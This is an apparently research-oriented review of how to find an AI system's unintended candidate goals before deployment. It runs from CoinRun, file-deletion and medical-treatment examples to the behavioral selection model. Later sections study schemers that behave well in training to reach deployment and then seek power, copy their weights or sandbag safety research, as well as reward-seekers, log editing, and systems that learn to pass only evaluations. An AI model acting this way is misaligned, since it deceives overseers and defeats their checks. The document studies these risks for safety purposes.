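# Finding an AI system's unknown candidate goals before deployment

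## Why testing for a learned goal starts from a list of candidates

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training rewarded the goal its developers intended. Researchers can often test for a particular unintended goal, but they first need a candidate goal, one that fits the system's behaviour so far and is stated clearly enough to test. The usual example of goal misgeneralization, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses, is an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game.

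In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that its actions bring in more reward. Reaching the coin gave 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

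When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents skipped it far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced skipping further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that went for coins anywhere.

The number of coins collected is poor evidence about the goal, because an agent running to the right hits some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their original agent earned almost the same reward as before.

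Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of ability. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system is still capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that it can be quickly tuned to it, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally. They show both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own penalties. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022)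 note that they had not designed this case. They also distinguish it from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward, whereas the reward here was correct.

### World-model agents and language agents

The CoinRun agent turns a picture of the game fairly directly into a move. Its network has an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, but no separate part that predicts what the game will do next. Many newer agents have such a part. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses the term "world model" broadly, for a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A world-model agent learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to help choose actions.

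*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that shows the parts clearly. An encoder compresses each image into a set of numbers. These numbers, together with a running memory of earlier inputs and actions, form the latent state, which is the agent's summary of its situation. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces an imagined rollout, a short simulated sequence of events that doesn't require playing the real game. DreamerV3's rollouts last 16 steps, and its critic estimates the rewards beyond them. The actor learns from these rollouts and afterwards chooses actions without simulating future steps.

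Other agents plan while they act by generating many possible action sequences from the current latent state, rolling each one forward and scoring the results. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this imagination-based planning. In such an agent, the learned reward predictor largely serves as the goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if the reward predictor has a systematic bias, a more accurate model of the environment can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

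A language agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, over many steps. Developers train the underlying model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then adjust it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Language models can misgeneralize even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed a model, Gopher, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown quantities, and in every example questions about their values came before the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", although it had been instructed to answer once it had all the values.

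We can ask a language agent what it is trying to do, which we can't do with an agent like DreamerV3, but the reply may not help much. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the right answer to a series of questions had always been "A". The models followed this pattern even when it led to wrong answers, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention it.

### Intervention diagnosis

In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end of the level are confounded features because they occur together in training, so a researcher cannot tell from behaviour there which one the system is pursuing. The standard way to separate such features is intervention diagnosis, in which a researcher changes one suspected feature and sees whether the system's choices follow it. The researcher can change either the environment or the network's internal state, as researchers have done with a maze-running agent.

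1. The researcher names two features that could each explain the behaviour: the coin and the right-hand end of the level.
2. The researcher builds levels in which the coin stands somewhere else and the right-hand end stays where it was. These are distinguishing situations, in which the two candidate goals call for different behaviour.
3. The agent plays these levels, and also matching levels with the coin in its usual place.
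4. The researcher compares the choices. An agent that wants the coin should change its route when the coin moves.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar idea to define intention formally. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Under this definition, the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it runs to the end even when the coin is guaranteed. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin, because it stops heading for the end when a coin appears right in front of it.

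Both versions depend on step 1, in which the researcher lists the candidate goals. No later step can add to that list, which limits what the result means. Moving the coin gives good evidence that the agent is not pursuing the coin, but it supports "the right-hand end" only if the list of two was complete.

Published descriptions of the CoinRun result differ on the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues call it "move right". Shah and colleagues, using their own agent, call it reaching the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. Moving the coin does not distinguish between these goals.

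Langosco and colleagues recognised that the agent might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than pursuing the goal they had described, so they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept moving right, which favours "move right" over the wall or the coin's old location as its goal. Across 950 images, however, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, whether or not a coin was visible. In the passable-wall levels, its estimate peaked just before the wall. So one network contained two different proxy goals, meaning goals that call for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour in some other situations. The researchers could tell them apart because they had considered the wall as a possible goal.

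Suppose they had not, and had run one test that moved the coin and another that moved the end of the level. The table covers four hypothetical cases in which the agent's real goal is missing from the list. The coin sits on a ledge so that the agent can pass it without touching it.

| What the agent really pursues | Coin moved, end kept | End moved, coin kept | What a researcher with two names concludes |
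|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the new end | It wants the right-hand end |
| Ending the episode, which reaching the coin brings about | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | It wants the coin |
| A fixed distance from the start, where all training levels ended | Stops at the old spot, which is still the end | Stops at the old spot, beside the coin | The tests contradict each other |
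| The easiest ground, which the level generator redraws after any edit | Changes its route | Changes its route | It wants some of each |

If the agent's goal is to reach the wall or end the episode, the researcher gets a clean result but names the wrong goal, and the data show no sign of a problem. An agent that wants the episode to end would even appear to have learned the intended goal. If the agent has learned to travel a fixed distance, the results contradict each other, because it goes to whichever feature wasn't moved. A researcher who moved only the coin would miss the contradiction and again write down "the right-hand end". The redrawn ground is a failure of step 2, since the edit changed more than the intended feature, but the researcher has little reason to check the ground if it isn't on the list.

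The same dependence appears in the mathematics. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with a set of possible reward functions and a prior probability η(R) for each reward function R in the set. After observing a course of behaviour τ, they update by Bayes' rule:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

A reward function outside the set has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the agent does. In the paper's 20-by-20 grid world, the set could be listed in full, with one possible goal for each square the agent could reach, plus the moving goal itself. The method worked there, assigning a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to the wrong square and 0.07 for a policy that had lost its way. The paper also acknowledges that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define outside such settings.

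### From a toy game to a large system

Naming the features was easy in CoinRun because a level contains few things and the researchers knew which feature to suspect, having created the confound themselves by fixing the coin in place.

Even in a small game, though, a list of candidate goals can miss what an agent pursues. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the agents went out of their way to gather every key. Some also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory, which a list based on the game's rules would be unlikely to include. A list may also include an object that the network doesn't represent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help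 From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, though to a person the coin is the most obvious object in the level.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a world-model agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The game has hundreds of kinds of item, and the developers set the agent 20 tasks. A reward model learned from annotated events in the recordings, and the policy then practised in imagined rollouts to score well on that model. Nobody arranged the confounded features in those recordings, so there is no record of them. A player who reaches a diamond is usually deep underground, in the dark, and holding an iron pickaxe. A person can think of those features in a minute, but 300 kinds of item would give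 44,850 pairs to separate. That count also assumes that the agent's goal concerns items, when it might concern a patch of the screen or a stretch of time.

Broader training removes many confounds, as the 2% result suggests, but those that remain may be harder to see. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources, which helps in so many real tasks that training could consistently reinforce it as a goal. Shah and colleagues point to features that never vary during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. A scheduling assistant that has only booked restaurant tables for a user may have learned to book restaurants, or to arrange whatever the user prefers. Before a pandemic, both goals lead to the same bookings, and few people would have thought to list "no pandemic" as a possible confound. Shah and colleagues describe anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity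 before deployment as a core difficulty. More training of the same sort does not solve the problem either, because two goals can share all their optimal policies in training and diverge elsewhere, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out formally.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's behaviour in unseen environments can be predicted from its training. Anyone testing a particular system before deployment first needs to know where the candidate goals on the list come from when nobody built the confound, and how to tell if one is missing.

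## Deciding what the list must cover

Usually, far more goals fit the same training equally well than anyone could list. A small worked example shows roughly how many there can be, and what goes wrong when a researcher names all but one of the confounded features.

### Counting the goals that fit

Suppose a company trains a language agent to clear out old files by deciding whether to delete or keep each one. The intended goal is to delete files labeled "temporary". In training, every file with this label is also more than 30 days old and in a folder called "scratch", while the other files have none of these features. We can treat a goal as a function that takes a file's features and returns "delete" or "keep".

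Three features, each present or absent, make 2^3 = 8 patterns. Only two of them occur in training: all features present (delete) and all absent (keep). A goal could assign either choice to each of the other six, so 2^6 = 64 goals fit the training perfectly. They include "delete temporary files", "delete everything in scratch", and stranger ones such as "delete files with an odd number of these features".

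In general, k features that always occur together make 2^k patterns, and training settles two of them:

number of goals that fit = 2^(2^k − 2)

| Features that always occur together | Patterns missing from training | Goals that fit | Goals that depend on a single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 5 |

With two features, such as the coin and the right-hand end in CoinRun, the four goals are to reach the coin, the end, either one, or both at once. Describing goals as yes/no functions of the features leaves out goals that weigh features against each other. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once rewards can take any numerical value, infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's observed behaviour.

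These numbers are manageable if the researcher knows all the features, but a feature that nobody has named is harder to deal with. When the features are known, testing each missing pattern halves the number of remaining goals, so three features need six tests and four need 14. Ten features would need 1,022 tests, which a computer can easily run.

Suppose the old scratch files also have backup copies, because the company's backup system covers only that folder. Four features are now confounded and 16,384 goals fit, but the researcher has thought of only three of the features. To test the agent, the researcher takes files from the scratch folder and changes their labels, dates and locations to produce the six missing patterns. All of these test files still have backups. The agent deletes the ones with the temporary label and keeps the rest.

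The researcher's table has an answer in all eight rows, and only one of the 64 goals matches it: "delete temporary files". But the tests settled only six of the 14 missing patterns. The other eight are files with a backup and none of the named features, and the seven kinds of file with at least one named feature but no backup. Each could go either way, so 2^8 = 256 goals still fit the results. One is "delete temporary files if they have a backup, and old files if they don't", which would destroy the only copy of an old contract.

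The results do not reveal this, and neither would running the same tests on more files of the same kind. The researcher might have noticed something if a few of the test files had happened to lack backups, because the agent could then have treated two files in the same row differently.

Of the 256 goals, 224 would delete at least one kind of file that has neither the temporary label nor a backup. This fraction isn't the probability of an accident, because training doesn't draw goals at random. If the researcher knew that an extra feature never turns a "delete" into a "keep", only 166 of the 16,384 goals would have fit the training, and six would have remained after the tests. None of those six deletes a file without the temporary label. An assumption about what kinds of goal the system tends to learn can therefore rule out most of the 256 goals. But the training data cannot justify that assumption,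 so the researcher would need other evidence for it.

### Lemma 1 and its condition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contains a general version of this problem. It describes an environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which variables affect which others, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for the utility (the score). If some of the variables start to behave differently, the agent faces a new distribution. Training covers a set S of distributions, usually a small part of the possible ones. An agent is robustly capable on S if it follows an optimal policy in every distribution in S.

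The paper then defines two relations between the training objective U and some other utility function Ũ:

- The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if the two have the same set of optimal policies in every distribution in S.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is a possible distribution in which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. The paper doesn't put a number on "very badly".

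In the file example, U could be "delete temporary files" and Ũ the goal that switches to old files when there is no backup. Both goals require the same deletions throughout training, but they require different ones once the agent comes across old files without backups.

Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

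1. Take an agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere, both in training and outside it.
2. In training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, because of the ambiguity. The agent is therefore robustly capable by the developers' own measure.
3. The strategy may output any such agent, so it may output this one.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a distribution in which the agent does very badly by the standard of U while pursuing Ũ competently. This distribution lies outside S, since U and Ũ share their optimal policies inside it.

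The lemma depends mainly on the condition that the strategy may output any robustly capable agent. The paper calls a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The lemma is therefore about what developers can guarantee, not how likely training is to go wrong. Real training algorithms probably favour some goals over others, and developers who understood these biases could cross some goals off the list. The lemma also doesn't rule out evidence from inside the network. The paper's main theorem, on training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, likewise applies only to feedback that depends solely on behaviour. The paper suggests that methods for interpreting a network's internals could supply other feedback.

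One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, which are always right, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same answers in training. The two goals differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most want the agent's help. The paper also considers an engineer who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Training then separates the two goals but favours the wrong one, because any agent that does as well as possible in training will copy the engineer's mistakes. Training situations that separate two goals are therefore useful only if the reward in them is correct.

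The paper assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and sets aside the problem of "ontology mismatch", in which they don't. Under this assumption, developers could at least write down Ũ and check whether training separates it from U. They can't do this if they have no variable for the confound. The researcher in the file example has no variable for backups, and so can't write down the goal that depends on them. In the researcher's model, the six tests have removed all the ambiguity.

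### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even when we know an agent's goal, we may be unable to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict, assuming the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure and the agent has accurate beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment. The paper calls the agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

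Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart, and blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

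Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The training data don't show how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to the treatments at this blood pressure, so the agent's beliefs about their responses could vary. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0, even though both have the same goal.

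The paper proves exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

P₁(blood pressure is 1 and treatment works) + P₀(blood pressure is 1 and treatment fails) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the frequencies in the training data under treatments 1 and 0. The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The agent may therefore believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4, and a similar calculation shows that it may believe treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8. Neither term can be larger than the share of training patients whose blood pressure was 1, which was 40%. So no pattern of results from such a group could have settled the question, and the observer would have needed a group in which more than half of the patients already had this blood pressure.

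Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer knows only that blood pressure will somehow behave differently, they can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent with a proxy goal, such as its own definition of recovery in place of the measured one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the agent's behaviour in training again rules out nothing. Suppose instead that at least 90% of good measured outcomes also count as recovery by the agent's own definition. The observer then knows that the agent cannot consider treatment 1 worse than treatment 0 by more than 0.64, or treatment 0 worse than treatment 1 by more than 0.82. When the agent pursued the measured outcome, these limits were 0.4 and 0.8. Assuming a link between the goals therefore gives the observer some information, but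 in this example not enough to exclude either treatment.

A researcher therefore needs both a candidate goal, such as "cure the patient", and the agent's beliefs about the new situation to predict what the agent will do. Working out those beliefs may be easier with a world-model agent, since the researcher can feed the changed situation into its model and look at the predicted outcomes.

### Choosing the environments

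Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer of the medical AI has no control over the data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose the agent's environments learns much more.

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. If four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent will behave just as it would with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set only changes the units and the starting point. Experiments can't distinguish the two sets and don't need to. Amin and Singh distinguish such cases from "experimental unidentifiability", where two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some situation the experimenter hasn't yet tested.

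They illustrate this with a maze in which the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. X may be the only rewarding square, or the agent may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. One new layout reveals that y is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than four steps away.

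If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's algorithm finds the whole reward function in few steps:

1. The experimenter arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of states that could be the best one. The worst state can be found in the same way.
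2. In every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best.
3. The experimenter adjusts α for each state, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is about equally happy with either option. This gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the scale, the procedure would take about 27 environments: ten to find the best state, ten for the worst and seven rounds of gambles.

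Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-maze method still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. When an algorithm picked each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes.

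This may avoid the counting problem, but only if the experimenter knows beforehand that the agent acts optimally in every environment and pursues one fixed reward function throughout. The experimenter also needs a complete list of the states that the agent tells apart.

Trained networks often won't act optimally in strange environments, and the algorithm would treat that kind of failure as a preference. For example, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down.

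The list of states raises the same difficulty as before. If the experimenter in the file example lists all 16 patterns of file, a handful of experiments will identify the agent's goal. But if the experimenter lists only eight, ignoring whether a file has a backup, the algorithm cannot give different rewards to files with and without backups.

Rolland and colleagues study what an observer can learn from environments someone else has chosen. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls such an observer passive.

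According to the review of earlier work in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most active methods ask the expert for more demonstrations in particular states without changing the environment.

Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify a reward function, up to a constant, if they differ in the right way. Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two environments were not enough to identify the reward. When the researchers supplied the true reward's three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments identified it exactly. They knew which features to supply because they had written the reward themselves, whereas the researcher in the file example also had three features but was missing one.

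### When a list is good enough

Some uncertainty about a goal is harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments can fully identify a reward function if the situation includes something, such as the wind, that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent might get extra reward whenever the wind blows from the north, but it can't change the wind, so the extra reward doesn't affect its choices.

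They tested whether this matters in a 10-by-10 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step each time it moves. After observing agents under four distributions of wind, they could not identify the reward function. They then used the incorrect reward function they had recovered to compute a policy for a new distribution of wind, and that policy was optimal. Their general condition is that every reward function that fits the observed environments will give optimal behaviour in a new one if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

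The same reasoning applies to a list of candidate goals. Goals that call for the same choices in every situation the system will meet can share an entry. Goals whose differences could do serious harm need separate ones. None of these papers gives a criterion for candidate lists, but their results suggest one, which uses the idea of regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the score the policy gets:

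A list is adequate for a particular use of the system if, whenever a plausible goal would lead to a harmful choice, some entry on the list predicts the same choice. A choice is harmful here if it would cause high regret by the standard of the intended goal.

This is much less demanding than listing every goal. Suppose the company will only run its agent on files that have backups. Then the only one of the eight open patterns that can occur is a file with a backup and none of the named features. If the agent wrongly deletes such a file, someone can restore it, so "Delete temporary files" may be a good enough list by itself.

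If some files will lack backups, three of the open patterns matter: files that have no backup or temporary label and are old, in the scratch folder, or both. The 256 goals fall into eight groups according to what they do with these files, and three more tests would show which group the agent's goal belongs to. Most of the remaining patterns concern temporary files without backups, where the worst outcome is some clutter. The researcher can work this out only after thinking of backups, so nobody can tell that a list is adequate just by reading it.

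The entries also need the right level of detail. "The agent wants to tidy up" fits all 64 of the original goals and doesn't predict what the agent will do with an old file that has no label. An entry could instead spell out the agent's choice for every possible pattern, but there would be 16,384 such entries for four features. For an agent that sees a screen of 64 by 64 black or white pixels, there are 2^4096 possible images, and there would be even more entries than that.

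A useful entry is somewhere in between. For example, "deletes old files when there is no backup" covers many complete tables of choices. If an entry allows both a harmful and a harmless choice in a situation the system will encounter, the researcher should split it. The researcher can merge two entries if the choices they imply never differ in an important way.

All of this depends on knowing which situations the system will meet. Bellot and colleagues' result on unspecified changes suggests that developers have to say what may change and how, not just that conditions may change. This includes changes in what the system itself can do. For example, a trading agent might come to value a rising share index for its own sake. While it trades small sums, it can't affect the index, and it makes the same trades as an agent that only wants profit. With enough money to move the market, it would start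 to trade differently. A developer who had listed both goals as a single entry would have to separate them before increasing the agent's budget.

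## Deriving candidates from the training process

Researchers can list candidate goals by asking which goals the training would have rewarded, without looking at the finished system. The researcher in the file example began with features of the files, such as their age and location. A researcher who begins with the reward will find other kinds of candidate, such as "impress whoever grades the work", which someone studying the files would be unlikely to think of.

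In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use a causal graph to derive candidate goals from the training process. The graph brings together hypotheses about AI goals that people usually argue for separately, though they describe their work as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorts the possible goals of a future AI system into six categories and estimates how likely each is to matter.

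### How the behavioral selection model works

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. A cleaning robot might have a circuit that makes it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish appears in the middle of its view. If reaching for rubbish brings reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to it. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the system's actions depend on it. As an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern and measuring how much the actions change:

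influence in a context = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training "selects" a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as remote as a company's profits in ten years or as small as a closing bracket for every opening one. The term only summarises behaviour, so the network needn't contain a separate part that holds the goal.

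Two things then determine which motivations drive the system in deployment. The first is fitness, which is how strongly the behaviour a motivation produces causes training to select that motivation. The second is the "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely to develop.

The main example is a coding agent. Its reward in each training episode is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges the work. Some of the tests are wrong. The graph shows what the agent's actions can bring about:

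1. The actions affect how many correct tests the code passes, how many erroneous tests it passes, and the reward model's score.
2. These results determine the reward for the episode.
3. A higher reward gives the motivation behind the actions more influence in deployment, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced them.
4. Influence in deployment lets the agent bring about later outcomes, such as gaining long-term power or, in a stock example of an arbitrary goal, making huge numbers of paperclips.

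A side branch leads to the reward number in a log file. Editing that number has no effect on training.

To determine a motivation's fitness, we find what it pursues, X, on the graph and ask how much competently pursuing X would increase the motivation's influence in deployment. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests misses the reward for passing erroneous ones and for pleasing the reward model, so its fitness is below the maximum. An agent that pursues reward gets all the reward. An agent that wants paperclips in the distant future and understands its situation also gets all the reward, because it has to reach deployment first. We can see this without working out its individual actions.

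Training favours wanting a high number in the log file if the agent can't edit the file, because its best option is then to pass the tests, which training rewards. If the agent can edit the file, it may change the number and neglect the tests, in which case training doesn't reinforce the motivation. In general, training favours the pursuit of anything correlated with being selected, as long as the correlation holds when the agent tries to exploit it.

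### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Several very different motivations have the maximum fitness on this graph. They produce the same rewarded behaviour in training but can lead to different behaviour in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris group them into three families.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that comes shortly before selection on the graph. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which wants reward. An influence-seeker wants influence over the system's behaviour in deployment and will give up reward to get it. Developers could tell the two apart with an "honest test", by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away, but the influence-seeker declines because accepting would expose it.

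A reward-seeker's behavior in deployment is less clear, because there may be no reward to pursue. If the developers keep training the system while people use it, the reward-seeker carries on as before. If they don't, it may still act as though it were in training, since it can't rule out that it is. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore consider fitness-seekers more controllable than schemers, though still risky.

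Schemers want something that comes after selection on the graph, such as the paperclips. They behave well in training to reach deployment, where they are likely to seek long-term power because it helps with almost any long-term goal. A schemer's fitness can fall below the maximum if it finds a better route to its goal than being selected. For example, it might copy its weights to another computer, make a deal with the developers, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Its fitness can also fall if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity and gets caught. A schemer doesn't need to have the same goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus has schemed over animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness in others.

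Kludges are mixtures of motivations that together earn the maximum reward. A coding agent might want to pass tests, including wrong ones, and also want the reward model's approval. Some parts of a kludge matter only when a particular situation comes up, such as a test being wrong. Others operate only in certain contexts. Researchers at Anthropic produced a model that cares about exploiting flaws in the reward when it writes code but behaves as intended in chat. A kludge can also include fixed habits and rules that aren't aimed at any outcome.

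The behaviour of a kludge in deployment depends entirely on its parts. It could seize power when it gets the chance, or keep behaving much as it did in training. A kludge tends to do badly in a new training environment if it has no suitable habit. If the system can work out what would earn reward there, training will strengthen more general motivations and weaken the kludge. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motivation for each could be enough.

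The families don't cover every candidate. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a "wireheader", which wants certain activation patterns inside its own network that training has tied to success. They also describe a system that developers reward for steps which, in their judgment, will advance AI research in the long run. If the system comes to want that advance, its goal is correlated with its selection only because the developers designed the reward that way, and neither causes the other.

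### A worked example

Suppose the company in the file example scores each training episode as follows:

reward = number of files handled as the answer key says + score for the final report (0 to 3)

An episode has ten files, five of them labeled "temporary". The intended goal is to delete those five and report honestly. The employee who writes the answer key always marks temporary spreadsheets as "keep", and each episode contains one such file. A reward model gives 2 points to an honest report that admits some doubts and 3 to a report that claims complete success. The agent can learn both to keep temporary spreadsheets and to claim complete success.

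This list comes from placing possible goals on the graph. The "offer" in the last column is an honest test in which the company offers 100 points for deleting every file.

| Candidate goal | Place on the graph | Reward | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files and report honestly (intended) | Before reward | 9 + 2 = 11 | Deletes temporary spreadsheets and admits doubts |
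| Do what the company wants, with the false belief that it wants temporary spreadsheets kept | Before reward | 10 + 2 = 12 | Deletes them once convinced otherwise |
| Match the answer key and report honestly | Before reward | 10 + 2 = 12 | Keeps them even when convinced that the company wants them deleted |
| Delete temporary files and impress the reader | Before reward | 9 + 3 = 12 | Claims success after a deletion has failed |
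| Match the key and impress the reader (a kludge) | Before reward | 10 + 3 = 13 | Ignores the offer, since it concerns neither the key nor the report |
| Get reward | Reward | 10 + 3 = 13 | Accepts the offer |
| Be deployed | Selection itself | 10 + 3 = 13 | Refuses to be retired in return for ten years of free disk space |
| Keep the company's disks as empty as possible for ten years (a schemer) | After selection | 10 + 3 = 13 | Agrees to be retired on those terms |
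| See a high reward in the log | Side branch | 13, or 6 if it can edit the log | Edits the log when it gets access |

The last agent scores 6 if it edits the log, leaves the files alone and writes no report, because the key marks six files as "keep".

The false belief in the second row adapts a possibility that Mallen and Shlegeris raise in a footnote. When a well-meaning agent loses reward for refusing to exploit a faulty test, training may change what it believes the developers want without changing its goal. To predict what any of these agents will do in a new situation, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest drawing a second graph of the agent's beliefs about that situation, then asking which actions would bring about X. This fits the earlier finding from Bellot and colleagues that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour without also knowing its beliefs.

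The intended goal earns less than its competitors because the reward is flawed. The company could correct the answer key and the scoring of reports. It could also use inoculation prompting, which means changing the training instructions to match what it rewards. For example, if it told the agent to keep temporary spreadsheets, an agent that follows instructions would lose no points for following them.

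The list also changes if the company tests the agent before deploying it. Suppose it makes the offer in the table and deploys only agents that decline. Selection then depends on this check as well as on reward, and the reward-seeker fails. The agent that wants to be deployed and the agent that wants to empty the disks both pass if they understand what is happening. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that such checks ideally favour the intended goal but may also favour competent schemers. If developers repeatedly train against their own checks, the system may instead learn to behave well only during evaluations.

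### Implicit priors

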